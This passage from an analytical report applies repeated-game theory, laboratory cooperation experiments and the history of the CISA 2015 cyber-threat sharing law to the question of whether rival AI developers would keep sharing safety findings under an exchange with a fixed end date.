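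Hidden withholding also weakens the reputational incentive to share. In the reputation model, a self-interested B shares in quarter 6 so that A will share in quarter 7, when B plans to withhold and collect 3. Withholding in quarter 6 gains B an extra 1 but risks losing that 3 with probability d, so B shares in quarter 6 only if d is at least 1/3. If d is 0.1 and A shares through quarter 7 unless it discovers a breach, B would start withholding in quarter 4.

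Only a developer that shares for its own protection is unaffected, but partial protection also helps. If sharing a finding benefits the developer by 0.5 because it makes an accident elsewhere less likely, the required chance of renewal falls from 38 to 20 percent when d is 0.1, and from 76 to 56 percent when d is 0.02.

### When each developer has only its own evidence

In the cases discussed so far, both developers learn of a breach together. More often, A would have a hint that B withheld something, and B wouldn't know that A had it. This causes a different problem, because A may be unwilling to act on even a very good hint.

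In the review example, A and B each get 4 if both back the safety standard, 1 if both contest it, and 0 if they disagree. Both plan to share in quarter 8. Each then gets its own signal about whether the other shared. Each signal is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Each developer plans to back the standard if its signal indicates that the other shared, and to contest it if not.

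If A shares and its signal indicates that B withheld, A concludes that the signal is wrong, because it is sure that B is following the plan. A then cares only about what B will do at the review. A knows that it shared, so there is a 95 percent chance that B got a good signal and will back the standard. If A backs it too, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 4, or 3.8. If A carries out the punishment and contests it, its expected payoff is 0.05 × 1, or 0.05. So A ignores the signal. B can foresee this, so the threat does not deter it from withholding in quarter 8, when it can gain 1 and lose nothing at the review.

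More accurate signals don't help, because they make A even more confident that B saw a good one. A would contest the standard only if it thought B was less than 1/5 likely to back the standard.

The plan does work if both developers see the same two signals, errors included, and contest the standard whenever either signal is bad. Each then knows what the other will do. A developer expects a total payoff of 5.71 from quarter 8 and the review if it shares, and 4.14 if it withholds. Noise lowers each developer's expected payoff by only 0.29 compared with perfect monitoring.

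In *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, Bhaskar and van Damme (1997) analyzed the problem using an example of two traders who send each other fruit. Good fruit occasionally spoils on the way, and each trader sees only the fruit that arrives. A trader who is certain that the other sent good fruit assumes that any bad fruit spoiled on the way and keeps trading. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of rounds. They also found that the traders can punish each other if the same bad weather tends to spoil both shipments. For this to work for A and B, B's signal would also have to be bad about 80 percent of the time when A's was falsely bad.

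If A complained to B about what it saw, both would contest the standard, and A would get 1 instead of 4. A believes that B shared and that the signal was a mistake, so it would rather keep quiet. Bhaskar and van Damme show that talking fails for this reason whenever a punishment also hurts the accuser, and that it fails in a finite game of any length.

### Why punishment needs some withholding

A ignores a bad signal because it is certain that B shares, but if B sometimes withholds, A can learn something from a bad signal. Bhaskar and van Damme use this to construct an equilibrium in which each player randomly chooses between two plans. For A and B, one plan is to share in quarter 8 and then back the standard only after a good signal, and the other is to withhold and then contest the standard.

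With signals that are 95 percent accurate, the two plans do equally well when each developer has a 39 percent chance of sharing. A bad signal then means that B almost certainly withheld and will contest the standard, so A contests it too. Neither developer has to choose at random. Bhaskar and van Damme argue that small private differences in costs could produce the same behavior, as long as the other developer can't predict it.

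With this arrangement, however, each developer expects only 2.14 from quarter 8 and the review. Each would get 4 if they gave up on sharing in quarter 8 and backed the standard regardless. Better signals don't bring the developers closer to full cooperation either. As the errors disappear, the chance of sharing falls toward 1/3, which is the gain from withholding divided by the loss at the review.

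The punishment is too harsh. Withholding brings such a large loss that it can only stay as attractive as sharing if B is likely to withhold as well. Milder punishment, such as forgiving B half the time, would allow more sharing. But A has to do whatever B does at the review, so A can't decide to forgive alone, and the two need a way to forgive together.

This is possible if the players can all see a random event that has nothing to do with what they did, which economists call a *sunspot*. Suppose somebody tosses a coin in public after quarter 8. If it lands tails, A and B back the standard whatever they saw, and if it lands heads, they act on their signals as before. Each then shares with a probability of 76 percent and expects 4.75.

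| What A and B can see | Chance that each shares in quarter 8 | Payoff from quarter 8 and the review |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the other did | 100% | 6 |
| The same two noisy signals | 100% | 5.71 |
| Separate noisy signals and a public coin toss | 76% | 4.75 |
| Separate noisy signals, which both ignore | 0% | 4 |
| Separate noisy signals, which both act on | 39% | 2.14 |

If the signals were nearly perfect, the developers could punish slightly more than a third of the time and share almost every time. Bhaskar and van Damme proved that this works in their two-round game, so it doesn't require an endless future. The coin toss has to come after quarter 8 and before the review.

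Two companies are unlikely to settle a regulatory dispute by tossing a coin, but something less formal might work, such as a change of management that neither can predict and both treat as a fresh start. A general habit of overlooking half of all breaches wouldn't work, because each company would have to guess which half the other was overlooking.

### Getting an honest report

Communication works better when accusers have nothing to lose by speaking. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) studied companies that suspect each other of secret price cuts. Each company sees only its own sales, which can fall because a rival cheated or because demand was weak, so one may suspect cheating while another suspects nothing. Kandori and Matsushima constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, and proved folk theorems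 for them.

Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, explains that honest reports are hard to get because players don't want to trigger a sanction that would hurt them too. With three or more players, a breach may be detectable without hearing from everyone, and Compte proved a folk theorem for that case. He found no equally general result for two players, but showed that they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome.

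The opposite problem arises if the accuser benefits. When B's punishment is to accept A's draft of the standard, A gets 5 instead of 4, so it has a reason to complain even after a good signal. A and B could avoid both problems by each posting a deposit that goes to charity if the other reports a bad signal. With signals that are 95 percent accurate, a developer loses its deposit 95 percent of the time if it withholds and 5 percent of the time if it shares. The deposit therefore has to be at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, to outweigh the gain of 1 from withholding. This would work even in quarter 8 of an exchange that was certain to end, though A would have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth about its signal.

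Compte also found that players need less punishment if they delay their reports. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, gives an example of why a longer record helps. A player gets a good signal on 60 percent of days when the other cooperates and on 30 percent when the other defects. One day's signal is weak evidence, but over a year the player should see about 219 good signals if the other cooperates and 110 if the other defects. Sugaya proved a folk theorem for players who can talk, under weaker conditions on the signals than earlier work required. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, showed that two players generally don't need to talk if the range of possible signals is large enough.

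All these folk theorems need a game with no known end and very patient players. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) showed that patience and the precision of monitoring together limit how strong a player's incentive to cooperate can be. Patience can make up for poor monitoring, but a developer that expects to leave the field in two years can't wait for a long record. Over eight quarters, A would collect only eight signals.

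### A common signal in a game that ends

For a known end date, the most relevant theorem requires that everyone see the same signal. Hörner and Renault (2023), in *A folk theorem for finitely repeated games with public monitoring*, proved that players can then achieve almost any mutually beneficial outcome in a long enough finite game, even if the signal is noisy. They also assume a shared random signal, and three conditions have to hold:

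- The equilibria of the stage game must differ enough that players can reward or punish each one separately.
- The signals must allow players to distinguish one player's breach from another's.
- When the others hold a player to its minimax payoff, none of them can gain by departing from the punishment in a way that the signals would not reveal.

A prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet the first condition, so a common signal alone can't sustain sharing in an exchange that really ends after quarter 8. The theorem still doesn't apply if we add a review at which A and B can only back or contest the standard, because each outcome is equally good or equally bad for both. The condition holds if they can also adopt A's draft or B's draft. The simple plan of contesting after any bad signal still works without those drafts, but it punishes A for doubts about B.

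Hörner and Renault describe a three-player game in which the folk theorem holds with noisy monitoring if the game never ends, and with a known end if monitoring is perfect. It fails when monitoring is noisy and the end is known. Players who can sustain cooperation under either condition alone may therefore be unable to sustain it under both.

An outside body could give developers a common signal by sending them all the same report. The evaluators now working inside some AI companies might be able to do this. Even a report with errors would be more useful than accurate private hints if both developers received it and each knew the other had.

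### Who would pay to check

A could also check for itself, for example by hiring specialists to search B's public models for signs of a known flaw. But if A is sure that B shared, no result of the search would change what A does, so A won't pay for it. And if A won't search, B has no reason to share.

Searching is useful to A when A is unsure whether B has withheld information. If B withholds one time in ten and then contests the standard, a search lets A contest it too in those cases and get 1 instead of 0. The search is therefore worth 0.1 to A on average, so A won't search if doing so lowers its payoff by more than that. The less a search lowers A's payoff, the less often B has to withhold for searching to be worthwhile.

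Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, studied players who can secretly pay to see exactly what others did. A player who doubts the others still has no reason to look unless its best move depends on what it would see. Miyagawa and colleagues nevertheless proved a folk theorem that holds however high the observation cost is, and without explicit communication. Players check each other only occasionally, so the average cost stays low. This again requires a game with no known end, and eight quarters leave little time to spread out the cost of an expensive audit.

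If an outside inspector does the checking, somebody has to make sure the inspector actually looks. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2010) designed a contract that can motivate an inspector even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see what the inspector observes. An exchange might apply the idea by planting a few known breaches and paying the inspector for finding them.

### When less information helps

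Developers shouldn't necessarily see as much as possible of each other, because information about a rival lets a developer choose the best moment to withhold. Suppose that A loses 1 by sharing in an ordinary quarter and 2.5 by sharing when B is about to launch a model that would benefit from the finding, and that both kinds of quarter are equally common. If A withholds in quarter 8, it is always found out and loses 2 at the review. If A knows B's launch date, it withholds before a launch, because it would lose 2.5 by sharing and only 2 by withholding. If A doesn't know the date, it always shares, because its average loss from sharing is 1.75, which is less than 2.

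Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, give three examples in which a less informative signal allows outcomes that are better for everyone. Each is a two-round game, so the result doesn't require endless repetition. The players use *private strategies*, which depend on their own past moves as well as on the signal everyone sees.

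In one example, a player could gain 1 by cheating in the first round. The partner chooses at random between two moves in that round, and its second move depends on both that choice and the public signal. Normally, this makes the second move unpredictable. But cheating changes the signal so that the partner always makes the move that is worse for the cheater. The cheater is punished with a loss of 2, though the partner never knows that anyone cheated.

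In another example, with three players, if the third one cheats, the other two learn only that somebody did, and each blames the other. The way they react to this mistaken belief happens to punish the third player more than any coordinated response could.

These examples don't solve the problem for A and B. In the original table, a developer does better by withholding in quarter 8 regardless of what it believes, so confusion wouldn't change its choice. The example with the unknowing partner also fails after almost any small change to both the payoffs and the signals. A version of the three-player example still works after such changes, which suggests that uncertainty about who broke the rules could help in a larger group. But innocent members would then punish each other, which would be a strange way to run a safety exchange.

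### How quickly the news arrives

Late discovery can do nearly as much harm as a low chance of discovery. Suppose every breach in the renewable exchange comes to light, but only eight quarters later. A developer that withholds in quarter 8 can then also withhold throughout the next term before anyone finds out. It gains 1 now and 8 more if there is a next term, but loses the benefit of any term after that. Sharing requires q²V ≥ 1 + 8q, so the chance of renewal has to be at least about 40 percent, compared with 6 percent when discovery is immediate.

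In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the same question for two companies developing a dangerous technology. Each advances at a fixed speed until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits depends on how far the leader has gone. In their earlier model, pacing at moderate risk could last only if the lag was short enough. Here, the lag is the delay before a company's decision to stop becomes visible.

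If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point in every equilibrium. Backward induction favors restraint here because a company that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

If the news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race forever, and disaster is certain in that equilibrium. A company that stops first gives up its progress, while its unaware rival keeps advancing and the danger remains. In one numerical example, this equilibrium exists when the news takes more than 15 years on average, if the model's discount rate of 10 percent is annual. Equilibria in which both companies stop still exist at that speed, so slow news makes disaster possible but not inevitable. When the news travels fast enough, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium,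 and the average distance they go past the safe stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

The most surprising result is that faster news can keep companies that doubt each other from stopping. Suppose each thinks its rival might be reckless and never stop. They could agree to stop together on a given day, but each might prefer to wait for proof that the other had stopped. Faster news means each loses less by waiting, so both might wait and neither would stop.

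In the same numerical example, companies that see only about an 8 percent chance that their rival is rational can still stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, racing forever is the only equilibrium. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon see it and follow. Stopping together on an agreed day still fails, since each company would rather wait for proof. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make things worse, even though a larger one would help.

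The model covers halting development rather than sharing findings, and real companies can resume work after a pause. But developers exchanging findings could easily be tempted to wait for proof too. If A and B can each check whether the other has sent its finding before sending their own, both may hold back. They could avoid this by sending their findings to a third party that releases them together.

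If hidden withholding is the main obstacle, sharing should vary more with the type of finding than with the time left. Companies would share findings that rivals could easily learn they had, and would keep quiet about many internal incidents from the first quarter onward. Better detection would increase sharing throughout the term, and would do so more than extending the agreement.

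## Whether people stop cooperating when they know the last round

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of an end date from the effect of hidden withholding. In most of them, players see exactly what their partner did in each round, don't know who the partner is and have no dealings with them afterwards, so the relationship really does end with the last round. Most experiments find plenty of cooperation early on and little in the last round, whereas the pessimistic view predicts that players in this situation will defect from the first round.

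### Thirty games in one session

Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 players and ran a new one with New York University undergraduates. Each student played 20 or 30 repeated games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. The games lasted four or eight rounds, and the students knew which. They earned between $12 and $35, depending on their points.

Embrey and colleagues compare games by dividing the temptation to defect, and the loss from cooperating with a defector, by what each player gains when both cooperate. For A and B, both ratios are 0.5, because each amount is 1 and mutual sharing is worth 2. The students played either an easier game, with ratios of 1 and 1.42, or a harder one, with ratios of 3 and 2.83. Even the easier game was less favorable to cooperation than the developers' game.

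Embrey and colleagues also calculated how much trust each game requires. Suppose A considers only two plans, never sharing or sharing until B withholds, and thinks there is a probability p that B has chosen to share. Sharing then earns A 16 if B shares too and −1 if B never does, while never sharing earns 3 or 0. Sharing is at least as good when

16p − (1 − p) ≥ 3p, or p ≥ 1/14.

A therefore needs to be only about 7 percent confident in B. The students needed considerably more confidence.

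| Game | Trust required | Cooperation in the first round, games 1–15 and 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 1–15 and 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, four rounds | 100% | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% |
| Harder, eight rounds | 41% | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% |
| Easier, four rounds | 41% | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% |
| Easier, eight rounds | 19% | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% |

The harder eight-round game and the easier four-round game required the same trust, and their first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly. This is evidence against the common explanation that people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because they have more to gain from cooperating.

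Experience had two opposing effects on the students' cooperation. At first, many switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Later, most cooperated until a chosen round, or until their partner defected, and then defected for good. In the easier eight-round game, the share of play that fitted this pattern rose from 57 to 89 percent, which made the early rounds more cooperative. But students also learned to defect before their partner did. Among pairs that got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier every ten games. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner, and Embrey and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to these opposing effects.

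To predict how cooperation would change with more experience, the researchers fitted a learning model to each student's choices. A simulated player starts with beliefs about which plans its partners use, revises them after each game, and usually picks a plan that should earn a high payoff. In the easier eight-round game, cooperation was still declining after 1,000 simulated games. By then, cooperation in round 5 had fallen to 9 percent, but first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent even with far more experience than the students had.

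Cooperation unravels slowly in this game because players lose little by defecting too late. The best plan was to defect from round 7 or 8 in the first game and from round 5 or 6 in the last, but other popular plans earned nearly as much. When Embrey and colleagues gave the same simulated players the payoffs that make cooperation harder, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games, so the difference in speed came from the payoffs.

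The students' cooperation unraveled from one game to the next, as they met new partners and remembered what earlier ones had done. A and B might play only one eight-quarter game together, so the students' first games may be a better guide to A and B's behavior than the thirtieth. Among the experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed, the closest match is an eight-round game run by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, with both multiples at 0.67. Cooperation started lower in the players' first game than in their last, but it also fell less, from 50 percent of players in round 1 to 30 percent in round 8. In the last game, it fell from 87 to 23 percent.

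### A month of ten-round games

Thirty games may be too few to show where unraveling stops. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had the same people play on 20 consecutive weekdays (*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2017). They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 94 completed the experiment. Participants played up to 400 ten-round games each, with a randomly chosen partner for each game, and earned $107 on average.

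Over the first week, players began defecting earlier in their games, as the students had. After day 7, Mao and colleagues found no significant change from one day to the next. Overall, players cooperated in more than 84 percent of their choices, and in 15 to 20 percent of games neither partner defected.

The explanation seems to be that 36 players kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, even in round 10. From the second day on, they earned significantly less than the other 58, who had learned to defect shortly before the end. When asked why they cooperated, some of these resilient cooperators mentioned the other player's welfare, and others mentioned fairness or guilt. Some thought cooperation was in their own long-term interest, and some gave no reason.

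Mao and colleagues then simulated populations with different shares of resilient cooperators. Without any, players were defecting from round 1 within 400 games. When resilient cooperators made up 40 percent of players, the most common plan among the rest was to cooperate through round 8 and defect in round 9, and this lasted for at least 4,000 games. Cooperation collapsed completely when the share of resilient cooperators was below about 10 percent.

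Embrey and colleagues found in their simulations that removing the most cooperative students had only a limited effect. This likely differs from Mao's result because the resilient cooperators in Mao's model never change their plan, however often others exploit them. A month of real play supports that assumption better than a single session could, because some players who began as cooperators gave up after several days. A one-day experiment would have overestimated how many were resilient.

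The 40 percent figure is a rough estimate of p in the reputation model, the chance that a rival will reciprocate to the end. If each developer is unsure about the other, p has to be at least 1/3 for both to share through quarter 7. With the payoffs in Mao's experiment, p would have to be at least 1/2. Forty percent is slightly too low for that, which fits the finding that self-interested players usually stopped cooperating before round 9. It would be high enough for A and B if companies were as likely to reciprocate as the players in the experiment.

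More than 80 percent of players cooperated in the first round on the first day, compared with 40 to 60 percent in most earlier studies. This may be because they knew the experiment would last a month and could guess they would meet the same people again, though they could never recognize them.

### Known and random endings

If the date itself matters, people should cooperate more when they don't know which round is last. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared games of known length with games of the same expected length that could end at random after any round. A four-round game, for instance, corresponds to one with a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round.

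When the game ended at random, players cooperated 38 percent of the time. When they knew it would last four rounds, average cooperation started at 31 to 33 percent and fell to 20 to 22 percent by the last game, according to Embrey and colleagues' reanalysis. The gap already appeared in the first round, so players were taking the end into account from the start. In the last of the four rounds, they cooperated about as rarely as when they met a partner only once, which was about 9 percent of the time.

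Dal Bó also tested whether cooperation depends on the exact threshold in the theory. He used two nearly identical payoff tables. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the first only if the chance of another round is at least 0.54, and in the second only if it is at least 0.45. When the chance was 1/2, both partners cooperated in less than 3 percent of cases with the first table and almost 19 percent with the second.

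*The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) found a weaker effect. Eighty students in London each played a single game, with payoffs close to those of A and B (multiples of 0.44 and 0.67). Over the first 22 rounds, cooperation averaged 42 percent when players knew the game would end after round 22, and 60 to 61 percent when it could end at random from then on. With only ten pairs in each group, this difference was not statistically significant. The known end did cause a significant drop in cooperation in the last three rounds.

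Pairs varied widely around the average. Of the ten pairs that knew which round was last, three cooperated almost all the time, including one that never defected, and three others hardly cooperated at all. Two developers would be one pair, so even a reliable average would be little help in predicting what they would do.

Experience probably explains why the two studies differ. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers and estimated how players respond to the chance of another round, using payoffs equivalent to the developers'. In a player's first game, raising that chance from about 10 to 90 percent increases first-round cooperation only from 49 to 62 percent. By the fifteenth game, the increase is from 20 to 81 percent. In a later version of their paper, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in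 a prisoner's dilemma* (2011), Normann and Wallace also suggest that people need some practice before backward induction affects them much.

Developers entering their first safety exchange might therefore pay little attention to the end date until it is close. But they, and especially their lawyers, have experience with other agreements that expire, so they might consider it earlier.

### Whether players are protecting a reputation

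The reputation model predicts the usual pattern of early cooperation and late defection, but so do other theories. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that can distinguish them. In each round, one player moved first and the other responded. Players completed five ten-round games, then played five more against new opponents. In some sessions, first movers in the later games could see how their new opponent had behaved in the first five. The second movers hadn't known that this would happen, so they had no reason to cooperate in the earlier games just to impress later opponents.

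The reputation model predicts that this should have reduced cooperation, because a second mover who had once defected after the first mover cooperated could no longer pass for a reciprocating player. Yet cooperation rose overall. First movers trusted partners with a cooperative record more, but they did not trust partners with a bad record any less.

Cox and colleagues suggest that players guess when their partner will stop cooperating, without considering what the partner expects of them. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to start withholding in any of the eight quarters or never. A then does best by sharing through quarter 6 or quarter 7, either of which earns 7.3 on average, while withholding from the start earns 2.7. Uncertainty about when B will stop is enough to make sharing worthwhile for A, even if A doesn't believe that B might be a reciprocating developer.

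Reputation plays a larger role in other experiments. Cox and colleagues describe one by Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, in which a small fraction of players earned more by honoring a partner's trust than by betraying it. The other players often imitated them until late in the game, as the theory predicts. The theory fit their choices well on the assumption that players believed another 17 percent of their partners would honor trust even when betraying it would earn them more. But when later researchers changed the payoffs, players' behavior sometimes shifted in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

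In *Revisiting Strategic versus Non-Strategic Cooperation*, players knew whether the current round was the last. This separates people who cooperate only while more rounds remain from those who would cooperate anyway. Cox and colleagues report that between a third and two-thirds of the second movers who cooperated stopped doing so in the last round, so both motives seem to be common. The laboratory evidence supports the milder view's prediction about timing more firmly than it supports any single explanation for that timing.

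### When the results are noisy

Real developers get much less feedback than these players. In a 2006 experiment with ten-round games, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth let chance affect the payoffs, though players could still see each other's moves perfectly. This made players much worse at learning to cooperate, which in turn made cooperation less rewarding for their partners and slowed learning further. Safety findings have a similar problem. Their main benefit may be an accident that never happens, so a developer could receive several valuable warnings without seeing how much they helped.

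Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette published an experiment in 2019 that compared cooperation when players saw each other's actions perfectly, when both saw the same noisy signals, and when each saw noisy signals privately. Players sustained cooperation in all three cases. When signals were noisy, they were more lenient and often overlooked a single bad signal. This result is more encouraging than the theory, which predicts that simple punishments fail when signals are private.

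The games in that experiment ended at random, so there was always a chance of another round in which players could forgive or retaliate. Noise can still reduce cooperation in such games. Dal Bó describes an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which players cooperated less as a public signal became less accurate. The experiments on noise provide little evidence about a developer who has only private hints and also knows which quarter is the last.

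### Races between imaginary AI companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) present the choice as a race between two companies. They analyzed the decisions of 338 people recruited online. In each round, players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The leader at the end won a prize of 100 but risked losing everything they had earned. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

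The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Players never knew which round would be the last, so the experiment doesn't test a known end date. The experiment also differs from the developers' game because two players who both choose Unsafe earn more in that round than two who both choose Safe, and only the risk of losing everything makes Unsafe a bad choice.

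The researchers expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The positive findings are more tentative because they come from analyses the researchers decided on afterwards.

The clearest finding is that players copied their rivals. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. It also disappeared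 when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe.

The copying is probably the more useful result for a safety exchange, because the reputation model also predicts that a developer will lose its rival's cooperation if it openly withholds information early. A developer that thinks it is behind may also be less willing to share, though the race is only indirect evidence of this.

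Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models, again without revealing the last round. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Choices varied far more between people than they usually did between runs of the same model.

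The effect of falling behind depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When its instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50 percent) than when it was leading (63 percent).

Some models may also have misunderstood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. These results are some evidence about the models and prompts tested, but very little evidence about what the companies that build such models would do.

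### From students to companies

A student who defects in the last round gains a few cents, while a company might gain or save millions by withholding a finding, so the company has a stronger reason to work out the best moment to stop sharing. But higher stakes also make continued sharing more valuable. The trust A needs depends only on the ratios between the payoffs, so multiplying every number in the developers' table by a million would leave it at 1/14.

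Companies also decide in groups. Cox and colleagues summarize an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee in which teams of two played a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and discussed each move in a private chat. The teams started out less cooperative than individuals but became more cooperative with experience. Their messages show that they tried to predict when the other team would defect and to do so one round earlier. They didn't consider that the other team might be thinking the same thing, so they didn't reason all the way back to defecting in the first round. A company's strategists might reason a few steps further, but they would still have to guess how many steps their rival's strategists had taken.

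The findings about resilient cooperators are harder to apply to companies. A person can accept lower earnings out of fairness or guilt, but a manager may have to justify that choice to shareholders. If companies reciprocate less often than individuals do, p could fall below 1/3, and A and B would have to expect some withholding before quarter 7.

Most experiments also leave out things that could keep companies cooperating. The players are anonymous, usually can't talk to each other and don't suffer if their partner has an accident. The experiments' results are therefore most relevant to an exchange that really ends and covers findings a developer gains nothing by sharing. The drop in cooperation in the last round is the result most likely to apply to such an exchange, because it appeared among students, online workers and experienced players.

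A real exchange may also have more than two members. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, changed the number of players but kept the main payoffs the same, and found that larger groups cooperated less. Their games had no known end, so the difference didn't depend on an approaching last round. An exchange among six developers could therefore start with less sharing than one between A and B, even if both had the same end date.

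## What happened in three information exchanges with fixed end dates

Unlike most players in laboratory games, companies and governments usually still have to deal with each other after an exchange ends. Since 2015, American companies have shared data about cyberattacks under a law with an expiry date. In the late 1990s, they shared information about a computer fault expected on January 1, 2000. The United States and Russia exchanged data about their nuclear weapons under a treaty that ended in February 2026. Everyone involved knew these dates in advance, so the three cases can show whether sharing declines as an end date approaches.

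### A legal shield for cyber threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often shortened to CISA 2015, covers *cyber threat indicators*, such as the address of a malicious website, and measures for defending against attacks. Companies may share both with the federal government and with each other. They don't have to share anything, but the act protects those that do. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) describes the main protections:

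- Competitors can exchange threat data without breaking antitrust law.
- A company that follows the act's rules in good faith is not liable for sharing.
- The public can't obtain the data through freedom-of-information requests.
- Regulators face limits on how they use it.

In return, companies must remove personal information from what they share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The act therefore addresses most of the legal concerns the Frontier Model Forum has raised about sharing among AI developers.

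The protections seem to have saved a lot of time. Ari Schwartz, who directs the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said that sharing groups used to spend months, and occasionally years, debating antitrust agreements and privacy rules. Friedman (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015* that the groups mostly settled these in days after 2015.

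Much of the exchange takes place in information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), membership groups for particular industries. In one case from IT-ISAC's *A Decade of CISA 2015* (2025), a member of the technology industry's center found an unknown flaw in another company's product that attackers could exploit. The member told the manufacturer and the other members, who could then protect themselves two weeks before the manufacturer released a fix.

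The act was in force from December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025, under a sunset clause reproduced in Justia's *6 U.S.C. § 1510* (2019). Anything a company shared by the end date would stay protected after it. Sharing on the last day therefore carried no more legal risk than sharing in 2016, and the risk rose only for information shared after the act expired.

### Two lapses and three extensions

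Congress missed the deadline, and the act expired just as a government shutdown began. It has since lapsed once more, and Congress has extended it three times.

| Period | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force for its original term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed, until Congress renewed it on November 12 |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under the first extension |
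| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed, until the president signed a second extension on February 3 |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | In force under the second extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third extension, signed on September 2 |

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* (2025) gives the dates of the first extension, and DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) covers both lapses. The third extension was part of a stopgap funding law that moved the act's expiry to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records the signing.

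The February law also renewed the act retroactively from its original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The amended clause in PolicyRisk's *§1510 Effective Period* (2026) describes one unbroken period starting in 2015. Companies that shared information during the lapses therefore appear to have received protection, but they couldn't have been sure of it at the time.

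As of December 6, 2026, the act has five days left. Starks (2026) reported in November, in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, that the House version of the annual defense bill would extend the act for ten years but the Senate version would not. Renewal has support from both parties and the White House. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants Congress to restrict government pressure on social media companies at the same time. So the act's survival depends largely on a dispute that has little to do with how well the exchange works.

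### What companies did without the shield

Before the first lapse, Emily Park, a Democratic Senate staffer, said the flow of threat data might fall by 80 to 90 percent, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month*. Amy Shuart of the Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, expected company lawyers to take over decisions about sharing from security chiefs and stop most of it.

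Early reports from the lapse were milder. On October 8, 2025, Schwartz said companies were already sharing less because lawyers were returning to the process, but would never stop sharing completely. About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, said sharing between government and industry was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025).

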